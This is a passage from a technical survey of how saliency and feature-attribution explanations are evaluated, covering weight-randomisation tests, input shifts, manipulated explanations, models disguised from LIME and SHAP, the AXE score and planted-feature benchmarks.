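where $\theta_R$ stands for the randomised weights and $B(x)$ doesn't depend on them. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map also barely changed, and the part of it that passed through the skip connection was almost identical. Since the network had not changed much, neither should its explanation.

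A further argument applies to any ReLU network. Suppose one group of units is at least $K$ times as active as another, and random weights combine the two groups. Given that the strong group makes a positive contribution, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of weak units}}{\text{number of strong units}}}.$$

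This is about 6% with equal numbers of units and $K = 5$, and about 17% with nine times as many weak units as strong ones. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore probably dominate the output even after the upper weights are randomised, and methods that follow the activity will still highlight them.

For these reasons, a map shouldn't be expected to change completely in the early stages of cascading randomisation. But it should change once the entire network is random, because the lower part $\phi$ is then random too, and the trained skip paths and patterns of activity are gone. Guided backpropagation failed even at this last stage. This could be because random convolutional layers also respond to edges, but a map of those edges doesn't help a user who wants to know what the network learned.

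### The conflict with occlusion tests

The randomisation test also ranks explanation methods differently from tests that hide parts of the image. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions with the highest attributions in each of 1,000 ImageNet images, using three networks. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test ranked these methods in roughly the reverse order.

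Newer results show the same conflict. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, ran a deletion test that replaced the removed parts of each image with the average colour. On VGG16, guided backpropagation scored 2.302, integrated gradients 1.851 and a random ranking 1.585, where higher is better. They chose the layer for guided backpropagation on separate validation images, which gave it an advantage. On ResNet18, the corresponding scores were 1.757, 1.226 and 1.067.

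A map can be unaffected by the later layers and still highlight pixels that matter to the score. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a map of its edges will often mark regions that affect the classifier's score. Blurring those regions also removes the sharp detail that an edge-like map highlights. Neither comparison included an edge detector as a control ranking, so the success of guided backpropagation may show only that edges are important to these classifiers.

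Hiding pixels tests a map of the network that people use, although on strange images, while randomising weights tests the explanation method on a network that nobody would use. Binder and colleagues consider the pixel test more relevant in practice. They accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the explanation at all, but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass.

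### Repairs to the test

Binder and colleagues suggest fixing the test either by comparing only the pixels that the lower layers respond to or by removing the part of the map that passes through skip connections. They admit that both fixes are hard to define precisely and that the second has to be adapted to each architecture, whereas the original test works for any network.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two general repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One, Smooth MPRT (smooth model parameter randomisation test), adds a little noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps before comparing them. Random speckle tends to cancel in the average, so erratic maps improve a method's score less. However, averaging makes the test slower, and the test evaluates the averaged map, which may not be the one a user sees.

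Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It measures the complexity of the trained network's map, using the entropy of its attribution values, and does the same for a completely random network:

$$\frac{\text{complexity for the random network} - \text{complexity for the trained network}}{\text{complexity for the trained network}}$$

A large increase in the complexity of the maps after randomisation counts as a good result, on the reasoning that a trained network relies on a limited set of features and a random one does not. A method that always produces noise scores near zero because its maps are equally complex for both networks. Scoring noise this way corrects the worst fault of SSIM. The test also takes less time because the tester randomises the network only once.

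The new score misses changes that don't alter a map's complexity. If a map highlights the left half of an image for the trained network and the right half for the random one, its complexity is the same, so the explanation method would fail the test even though its output clearly depends on the weights. Hedström, Weber and colleagues found both repaired tests more reliable than the original in their experiments, but that doesn't show that a rise in complexity is the right thing to measure.

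### How researchers use the test now

Recent studies often use a shortened version of the weight randomisation test. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) randomised the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and scored the change in each explanation map as one minus the absolute value of its correlation with the original map. They used 32 photographs of cats and dogs for each of three training runs. The maps from all five explanation methods, including integrated gradients, changed moderately or strongly.

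The maps changed more for the larger convolutional networks than for the smaller ones, except for GradCAM's, which changed less for ResNet-101 than for ResNet-18. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests that this pattern could arise because gradients tend to be noisier in deeper networks, and not necessarily because maps of larger networks depend more closely on what the networks learned. A separate problem is that the score takes the absolute value of the correlation, so a map with every sign reversed would count as unchanged despite having a correlation of −1 with the original.

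Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* addresses a more basic weakness of the original test, which doesn't check how much the prediction changes. Tan switched off random groups of weights thousands of times and recorded the effect on both the prediction and the map. If the method is good, the map should change most when the prediction does. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of effects, and an explanation made of random values should score about zero.

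On MNIST, guided backpropagation scored 0.29, close to integrated gradients at 0.32 and well above GradCAM at 0.14. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where Tan used a deeper network, the scores fell to about 0.02 for guided backpropagation, 0.07 for integrated gradients and 0.01 for GradCAM. Guided backpropagation, which had failed most clearly in 2018, was thus among the best methods on MNIST, while GradCAM, which had passed, was weak on both datasets.

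*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) shows the effect of the similarity measure most clearly. It compared maps of a small medical-image classifier before and after complete randomisation. The classifier also produces its own map, listed below as "built-in". The overlap is the share of the top tenth of image patches that two maps have in common, and would be about 0.10 for unrelated rankings. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero for identical maps and rises as they differ.

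| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| GradCAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |

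RISE fails completely by cosine similarity but passes easily by rank correlation. Cosine similarity is misleading for RISE because it doesn't subtract each map's mean. The attributions in a RISE map are average scores, so they can all be close to the same positive number. For instance, the maps (100, 101, 102) and (102, 101, 100) rank three pixels in opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.9999.

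Angelakis calls integrated gradients the most sensitive method on all four measures, but the figures support this only for cosine similarity and divergence. By rank correlation, four of the other five methods retained less of their original order, and by overlap, integrated gradients came second to last. Each row is based on only 28 maps, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between 0.999 and −0.076 is far too large to be due to chance. RISE also has access only to the network's scores, so it would be very odd to conclude from the cosine similarity that its maps do not depend on the model.

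## Changing the model or the input while the predictions stay the same

Randomising a network's weights destroys its predictions, so its saliency maps should change. A tester can instead change the network or the image without changing the predictions. If the map still changes, the explanation method may have responded to something irrelevant. But the network may now be computing the same predictions in a different way, and then a faithful map should change.

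### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same constant $m$ to every input and cancelled it inside the network. A unit in the first layer computes $w\cdot x + b$. If the input becomes $x + m$ and the bias becomes $b - w\cdot m$, then

$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b.$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the predictions and gradients don't change. Gradient times input does change, because each attribution gains the term $m_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

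Suppose a model computes $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ on an image with one white pixel and one black one. With white as 1 and black as 0, the image is (1, 0). Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes it (0, −1), and the adjusted model, $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 5$, still outputs 3.

| Method | Original attributions | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3 and 0 | 0 and −2 |
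| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | 3 and 0 | 0 and −2 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

A pixel value of zero means black before the shift and white after it. The model gives the image a score of 3, an all-black image 0 and an all-white image 5, so both integrated gradients attributions are correct for the references they use. It would be a mistake to keep zero as the reference after the shift has changed its meaning.

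Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network that classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy, and the results matched the table. Guided backpropagation also passed, while LRP, which has an implicit reference of zero, failed. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

A black reference does not always help. When the constant added to the input was a checkerboard image, the checkerboard appeared in the maps, because the lowest pixel value no longer meant black everywhere. Kindermans and colleagues also chose a shift that made a cat appear in the explanation of a digit. Moving the reference by the same $m$ would have prevented both results, since $(x+m)-(x'+m) = x-x'$. The test therefore mainly shows why users should define the reference by what it depicts. Users of gradient times input are at greater risk of these errors, because that method has no reference to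 adjust.

Passing the input-shift test is weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model. An edge detector, which ignores the model, would pass when the shift is the same for every pixel. Guided backpropagation passed only because the two networks had the same weights, and it can give different attributions when the same function is written with different weights. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ are the same function. At (1, 1), guided backpropagation gives attributions of 1 and 1 for the first formula but 1 and 3 for the second, because it discards the negative signal.

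### Small changes to an image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to an image that were too small to see and altered the explanation map without changing the predicted label. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusted the pixels in the direction that changed the map most, within a fixed limit per pixel. In one example, the changes moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it.

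"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" reports tests of the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. Even random noise of 8 units per pixel left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000. The noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, so that figure overstates its effect. Deliberately chosen changes to the photographs altered the maps much more, although integrated gradients was the least affected of the three methods.

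To explain the fragility, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient after a small change $\delta$ to the image as $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a model of the form $g(w\cdot x)$, each attribution changes by the proportion

$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\,w\cdot\delta,$$

and $w\cdot\delta$ can become large when many pixels each change slightly. This explains how tiny changes can add up, but not how the map changes shape. The proportion is the same for every pixel, so a heatmap of relative sizes would look the same.

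A small change to the input can reverse a saliency map even when the prediction stays the same and both maps are correct. For example, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ equals 1 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. The gradient is correct at both points and changes abruptly because the function has a corner where $x_1 = x_2$. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results the same way, saying that the network is fragile and the saliency method is "doing what it is supposed to do".

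### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made explanation maps match a target of their choice. For instance, they could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat while the network's output stayed almost constant. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried, including guided backpropagation and LRP.

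Their theory covers the gradient. All the inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If $n$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two nearby points $p$ and $q$ on the surface of a smooth network,

$$|n(p) - n(q)| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,q),$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its strongest curvature. On a circle of radius 1, moving a distance of 0.1 turns the gradient by about 6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.05, the same distance turns it by about 115 degrees. ReLU networks have sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite.

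Dombrowski and colleagues suggest computing the map from a smoothed copy of the network, in which $\ln(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$ replaces each ReLU. They found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well. If we write the earlier model as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and smooth it this way, the gradients at the two points become about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502). The map is now stable and gives the two features nearly equal weight, which is reasonable. But the smoothed model outputs 1.69 at (1.00, 0.99) instead of 1, so the map explains a somewhat different function from the original model.

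Whether an unstable map is a bad explanation depends on what the user wants to know. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), but setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the score by only 0.01, so the gradient was a poor guide to the effect of removing a feature even before the input changed. A tester who finds that a map has changed should therefore check whether the effects of removing features have changed too. If they have, the basis for the model's decision may really differ between the two images. If they haven't, the map is unsuitable for questions about removal.

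A standard criterion for explanations is that they stay similar when the inputs are similar. Stefanowski (2026) points out in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that meeting such criteria doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

### Different models with the same predictions

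Models that give the same answers can also differ in other ways without anyone intending it. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) warns that the choice of distance measure in a classifier can change its explanations even when performance is similar.

A model's owner can also deliberately change its explanations while keeping its predictions the same. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) describes a bank whose model scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

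| Model | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Altered weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

The altered model's gradient suggests that gender hardly matters, but this is true only of an imaginary applicant whose tax changes while income stays fixed.

Anders and colleagues proved a general version. If the data vary in only $d$ of $D$ possible directions, another model can match the original's predictions on all the data while having a gradient map close to any chosen target. With the maps suitably scaled, the average squared difference from the target is at most $d/D$. Images have many pixels but vary in comparatively few directions, so this bound can be small. They also trained image classifiers whose maps showed the number 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

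Their remedy keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. Both loan models then have attributions of about 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax. This reveals the discrimination, but it also attributes some of the original model's decision to tax, which that model does not use.

### Models disguised from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP query a model on altered records, many of which resemble no real person. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that applies a biased rule to records that look real and a harmless rule to records that look artificial. The explanations then mostly reflect the harmless rule, even though the model applies the biased one to real people.

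Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased rule used only race, and the harmless one used a decoy, an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the decoy first for every defendant in the test set. In one case, the attribution of race went from −0.42 to 0 and that of the decoy from 0 to 0.42. The disguise worked less well against SHAP. With one decoy, race was no longer ranked first for 84% of defendants, and with two decoys, for 67%.

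The predictions did not always stay the same. Models built to hide their bias from LIME made the same predictions as the biased rule on every test case, but those built to hide it from SHAP did so on only 91% of cases for COMPAS, 80% for a German credit dataset and 75% for a dataset on crime in American communities. Some of the changes in SHAP's explanations may therefore reflect real changes in the decisions. Researchers have since proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

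### Three principles for scoring explanations

A test that alters features at random may query the same artificial records as LIME and SHAP, so a disguised model could mislead the test too. Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for a score that avoids this:

- *Local contextualization*: the score should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs.
- *Model relativism*: it should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
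- *On-manifold evaluation*: it should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the data.

They use the first two to argue against scores that compare an explanation with a linear model's coefficients. If the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation with two positive attributions in the right order gets the maximum on several of these scores. The same explanations would also get the maximum if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, although the second feature would then hardly matter.

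The third principle rules out sensitivity scores. Rawal and colleagues consider scores that add noise to an input $x$ and measure how well the attributions $\phi$ predict the model's response at each noisy point $z$:

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = \sum_z F\big(f(z),\; f(x) + \phi\cdot(z - x)\big)$$

Here $F$ measures the error. The attributions that minimise this loss are the output of an explanation method, which automatically gets the best score. The choice of noise determines which method this is. With squared error and Gaussian noise, it is a form of LIME. As the noise shrinks, it becomes the gradient, and another choice of points and weights gives SHAP.

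As with the deletion test, the user's question can justify a particular choice. But Rawal and colleagues' objection also applies to their proposed alternative.

### How AXE works

Their score, AXE (ground-truth agnostic explanation evaluation), rates an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output. It never queries the model on an invented input. The tester does the following:

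1. Record the model's prediction for every row of a real dataset.
2. For one row, take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
3. Find the $k$ rows closest to it on those features alone.
4. Predict the model's output for the row from its outputs for those neighbours.
5. Repeat for every row and report the share of correct predictions.

The tester can also repeat this for every $n$ and combine the results into one number.

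Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive. If an explanation of the point (2, 2) ranks $x_1$ first, AXE scores it using points with a similar $x_1$. These come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always outputs 1, so the score is about 1. If the explanation ranks $x_2$ first, the points come from the two upper clusters, where half the outputs are 1 and half are 0, so the score is about 0.5.

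They compare AXE with PGI (prediction gap on important features), a sensitivity score computed by adding noise to the top features and averaging the change in output. Noise in $x_2$ never changes this model's output, and noise in $x_1$ changes it only when it moves the point across zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens about 3 times in 100,000. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens 16% of the time, but many noisy points then fall between the clusters. PGI never scores $x_2$ above $x_1$ here, but with little noise it can't distinguish them.

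The published AXE algorithm doesn't exclude a row from its own neighbours, which could make every explanation look perfect when $k = 1$. Its scores for single explanations are also coarse. For the diabetes prediction that four methods explained differently, Rawal and colleagues used five neighbours and got 0.4 for the gradient, 0.6 for LIME, 0.8 for integrated gradients and 1.0 for SHAP. If each score is the share of neighbours with the right prediction, SHAP's lead over integrated gradients comes from one neighbouring patient.

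### Detecting the disguised models

Rawal and colleagues recreated ten disguised models from the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used. They wrote one set of explanations that named the protected attribute (race or gender) as most important and others that named a decoy, then checked which set scored higher on average. These are the results for the six models with one decoy:

| Dataset | Disguised from | AXE, protected attribute | AXE, decoy | PGI, protected attribute | PGI, decoy |
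|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | LIME | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| German credit | SHAP | 0.990 | 0.690 | 0.037 | 0 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.992 | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.968 | 0.761 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| Communities and crime | LIME | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.103 | 0 |
| Communities and crime | SHAP | 0.985 | 0.765 | 0.089 | 0.006 |

AXE preferred the correct explanations for all ten models. PGI was wrong for three. A companion score, which adds noise to the unimportant features and should stay low, was wrong for seven. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, report a "100% success rate" at detecting such disguises, based on the same ten models. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.)

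Rawal and colleagues say that PGI failed because it is so similar to LIME and SHAP. But PGI was right for four of the five models disguised from LIME, perhaps because it altered only one feature at a time here, which makes a record look less artificial.

The detection task was also easy for AXE. Every explanation in a set named the same feature, so the score was the accuracy of predicting the model's decisions from that feature alone. The biased rules used only the protected attribute, and most of the decoys were invented features unrelated to it. An auditor could have found the same discrimination without explanations, by checking how closely the decisions followed race or gender. A decoy that closely tracks race, such as a postcode, would have made the test harder.

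### Does AXE show that the model used a feature?

In the loan example, tax is always 0.4 times income, so the applicants closest in tax are also the closest in income. AXE must give the two features equal scores, even though the original model ignores tax.

AXE can't distinguish two models that make the same predictions on the dataset. It uses only the data, the predictions and the explanation, so a given explanation gets the same score for both models. This puts two of the principles, model relativism and on-manifold evaluation, in conflict. In the 2026 paper, model relativism requires a score to favour different explanations when models make similar predictions by different mechanisms. If one model uses income and another uses tax, but they make the same decision for every realistic applicant, a test that doesn't look inside the models can distinguish them only by their responses to unrealistic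 applicants. On-manifold evaluation forbids using those responses.

AXE can also prefer a feature that the model ignores, even when no features are duplicates. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent coin flips and the model outputs 1 when they differ. A third feature, $x_3$, matches the output 90% of the time, but the model doesn't use it. With a large dataset and many neighbours, the scores are approximately:

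| Ranking | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=3$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ (correct) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ (unused feature first) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

The wrong ranking scores better because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts anything alone. Intervening on the features gives the right ranking, because flipping $x_1$ always changes the output and flipping $x_3$ never does. The flipped inputs are still in-distribution, since all eight combinations of the three features occur in the data.

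AXE therefore shows that the marked features are associated with the model's decisions. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether decisions vary with race, but AXE can't show that the model would have decided differently if only the recorded race had changed.

Another limitation is that AXE ignores most of the explanation. An explanation with every sign reversed gets the same score, because AXE takes the relationship between features and predictions from the nearest neighbours. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, object to a similar test because a flexible learner can recover information that the explanation doesn't contain. They instead turn the attributions for each feature into a curve, add up the curves and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's output on new data. They fit only a constant, so reversing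 the signs would make the score much worse.

Even this stricter score measures association. For the earlier model $f = x_1$, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, an explanation that attributes the output entirely to $x_2$ reproduces every prediction. A tester needs data in which the features can vary separately. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses artificial data so that a tester can change one feature without creating a strange input.

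## Models trained to rely on a known feature

A tester who controls the training data can plant a feature, such as a watermark, and arrange the labels so that a model must rely on it to be accurate. The tester can then check whether an explanation of an accurate model identifies that feature, without asking people which pixels look important.

### Making the planted feature necessary

Adding a watermark to every image of one class doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. If every X-ray with cancer has a timestamp, a network could still diagnose the disease from the tumours, and a map that leaves out the timestamp could be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, rule this out by weakening the link between the original image and its label:

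1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise.
2. Alter the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive.
3. Train a model and measure its accuracy on new images prepared in the same way.
4. Measure how much of the attribution falls where the alteration can appear.

A model that ignores the watermark can at best work out the original label, so its expected accuracy is at most

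$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$ the new labels are random, so a model that ignores the watermark can't do better than chance. With $r = 0.8$ it can reach at most 80% accuracy, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark at least some of the time.

A model could also exceed this limit by luck. On 200 test images with $r = 0.5$, a model that doesn't use the watermark has about a 1 in $10^{44}$ chance of getting at least 95% right. With $r = 0.9$ the chance is about 0.8%, so the guarantee is much weaker when most of the original labels are kept.

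The tester must also allow for a model that uses the absence of a feature. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can call an image negative because the top is empty, and a map that highlights the empty strip is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore combine all the places where any alteration could appear into one region $R$, and compute its share of the attribution:

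$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in R}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}$$

When the labels are coin flips and the model is nearly perfect, they expect a share close to 100%.

### One hundred bird classifiers

Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of bird species that a neural network often confuses, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They altered the photographs in five ways: blurring the edges of the picture, darkening its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, scattering random pixels in a stripe, and adding a small watermark. They trained 100 networks with randomly assigned labels, each on a random pair of similar species and a random alteration. They evaluated only the maps from the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

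None of the five explanation methods came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image. A map of random values would have put about 40% there. The methods also found the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. LIME, for instance, can cover up a watermark and record the effect, but it can't easily add one.

As a network becomes more accurate during training, it must rely more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should rise. This share rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also gave larger watermarks a higher share than smaller ones, which is unhelpful because developers most need the map for artifacts that are easy to overlook. Zhou and colleagues also trained 120 networks with values of $r$ from 0.5 to 1. When the Shapley rule is used to split the credit for a perfect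 model's accuracy, the alteration gets at least $1.5 - r$ of it, or 60% when $r = 0.9$. The share SHAP gave the alteration fell clearly as $r$ rose for watermarks, but not for the other alterations.

The expected share of 100% is too strict, though. High accuracy proves that a network uses the planted region, but not that its score ignores everything else. Take the model

$$f = w + 0.05\,(b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_{100}),$$

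which answers "positive" when $f$ is above zero. Here $w$ is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it, and each $b_j$ is an irrelevant pixel that is 1 or −1 at random. The irrelevant pixels mostly cancel, so the model is right about 98% of the time. Their absolute attributions do not cancel. The watermark gets 1 and the hundred pixels get 0.05 each, which adds up to 5, so a correct map gives the watermark a share of only 17%.

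Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other pixels may distract an imperfect network, but they consider the effect small because it causes at most 5% of errors. The example shows that a large share of the attribution can occur alongside few errors, so SHAP's 69% may be more accurate than it looks. The lack of an upward trend during training is better evidence against the other methods, because it doesn't depend on what the exact share should be.

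### Articles in beer reviews

The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their model classified over 97% of the test reviews correctly, which it could only do by using the articles. The model's attention mechanism gives each word a weight, and people often read these weights as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% on average.

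In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the articles in the other half were decoys. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average and the decoys received 12.6%.

The articles may get little attention because a recurrent network processes the whole review in both directions before the attention step. The vector for "beer" may therefore already contain information about a nearby "the", and the model can use the article through the weight on "beer". Since the model can rely heavily on the articles while giving them little attention, the weights are a poor guide to the words that matter.

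Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone, did better. Nearly all of them selected the articles when there were no decoys. With decoys, some missed informative articles and selected uninformative ones. The classifier cannot use words outside the selection, but it may ignore some of the selected words.

### Earlier designs that left the model a choice

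Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, in every combination, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. They then compared the attributions given to the pasted object in the two networks, assuming only that a dog, for example, should matter more to the object network. This test doesn't require knowing the correct attribution for the dog in either network. Of the saliency methods, GradCAM showed the largest difference.

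They also trained ten networks to classify scenes. Only pictures of bamboo forests contained a dog in the first network's training data, so a dog was enough to identify the scene, while pictures of all ten scenes contained one in the last network's, so it didn't help. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% for the first network, but only from 95% to 93% for the last. GradCAM's attributions to the dog closely tracked this decline in its effect across the networks, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed.

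Zhou and colleagues object that the first network could have recognised the forest and ignored the dog. The training data allowed this, but Yang and Kim checked the trained network, and a fall of 19 points is good evidence that it used the dog. Zhou and colleagues reply that networks may behave erratically on edited images. This is a reasonable worry about another check, which replaced whole scenes with grey, but less so about a photograph of a bamboo forest with no dog pasted into it.

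Their objection is much stronger against *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Adebayo and others. That study always put dogs on one kind of background and birds on another, and counted a map as correct if it highlighted only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same images and found that it was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both, so the background could not be assumed to be the only correct answer. Cutting out the dog also leaves a dog-shaped hole, so even the background contains information about the animal.

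Another solution is to train the model without controlling which features it uses, then measure how much it relies on each one. The FunnyBirds dataset contains artificial birds built from parts such as beaks and wings. A tester removes one part, redraws the bird and records the fall in the model's score as that part's true importance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* extends this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and reports significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods. The redrawn images resemble the model's training images, but the measurement is still a form of occlusion, so it assigns zero importance to both the beak and the wings if either alone is enough to identify the bird.

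### Shortcuts that the user doesn't know about

A developer searching for an unexpected fault does not know where to look, unlike a tester who planted a watermark. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies this harder case, using the hypothetical example of an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

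They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each collection they planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. They did not reassign the labels, so they had to check that each network had learned the shortcut. Their spurious score takes images that lack the signal and that the network does not put in the planted class $c$, and measures how often adding the signal moves them there:

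$$\text{score} = \Pr\big(\text{prediction with signal} = c \;\big|\; \text{prediction without signal} \ne c\big)$$

A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. This tests the trained network directly, so it avoids most of the objection to the 2020 design. It shows that the tag can override the rest of the image, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the rest when a tag is present.

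Three measures then compare maps using SSIM, the image-similarity index from the randomisation tests:

- The *known-signal* measure compares the spurious network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. It should be high.
- The *cause-for-concern* measure compares the two networks' maps of an ordinary image. If it is high, a user who has no tagged images will see nothing wrong.
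- The *false-alarm* measure compares the two networks' maps of a tagged image. It should be low, because only one of the networks uses the tag.

These are the results for bone age:

| Method | Known signal, tag | Known signal, blur | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
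| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All four methods marked a visible tag fairly well but a blurred background badly. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best, but it also gave the most similar maps for the two networks, as expected from its failure on the randomisation test.

The false alarms are the most damaging result. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal network's maps of tagged images with the ideal map for the spurious network. For dog breeds, the gradient scored 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the network that used the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from this whether the network used it.

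The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but three of the four methods have values between 0.35 and 0.39, which means only weak similarity by their own scale. The two networks' maps of ordinary images did differ, but it's unclear whether the shortcut caused this, since two normal networks trained from different random weights might also produce different maps. Comparing two such networks would have helped to show whether it did.

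### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) scores, influence-function results, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

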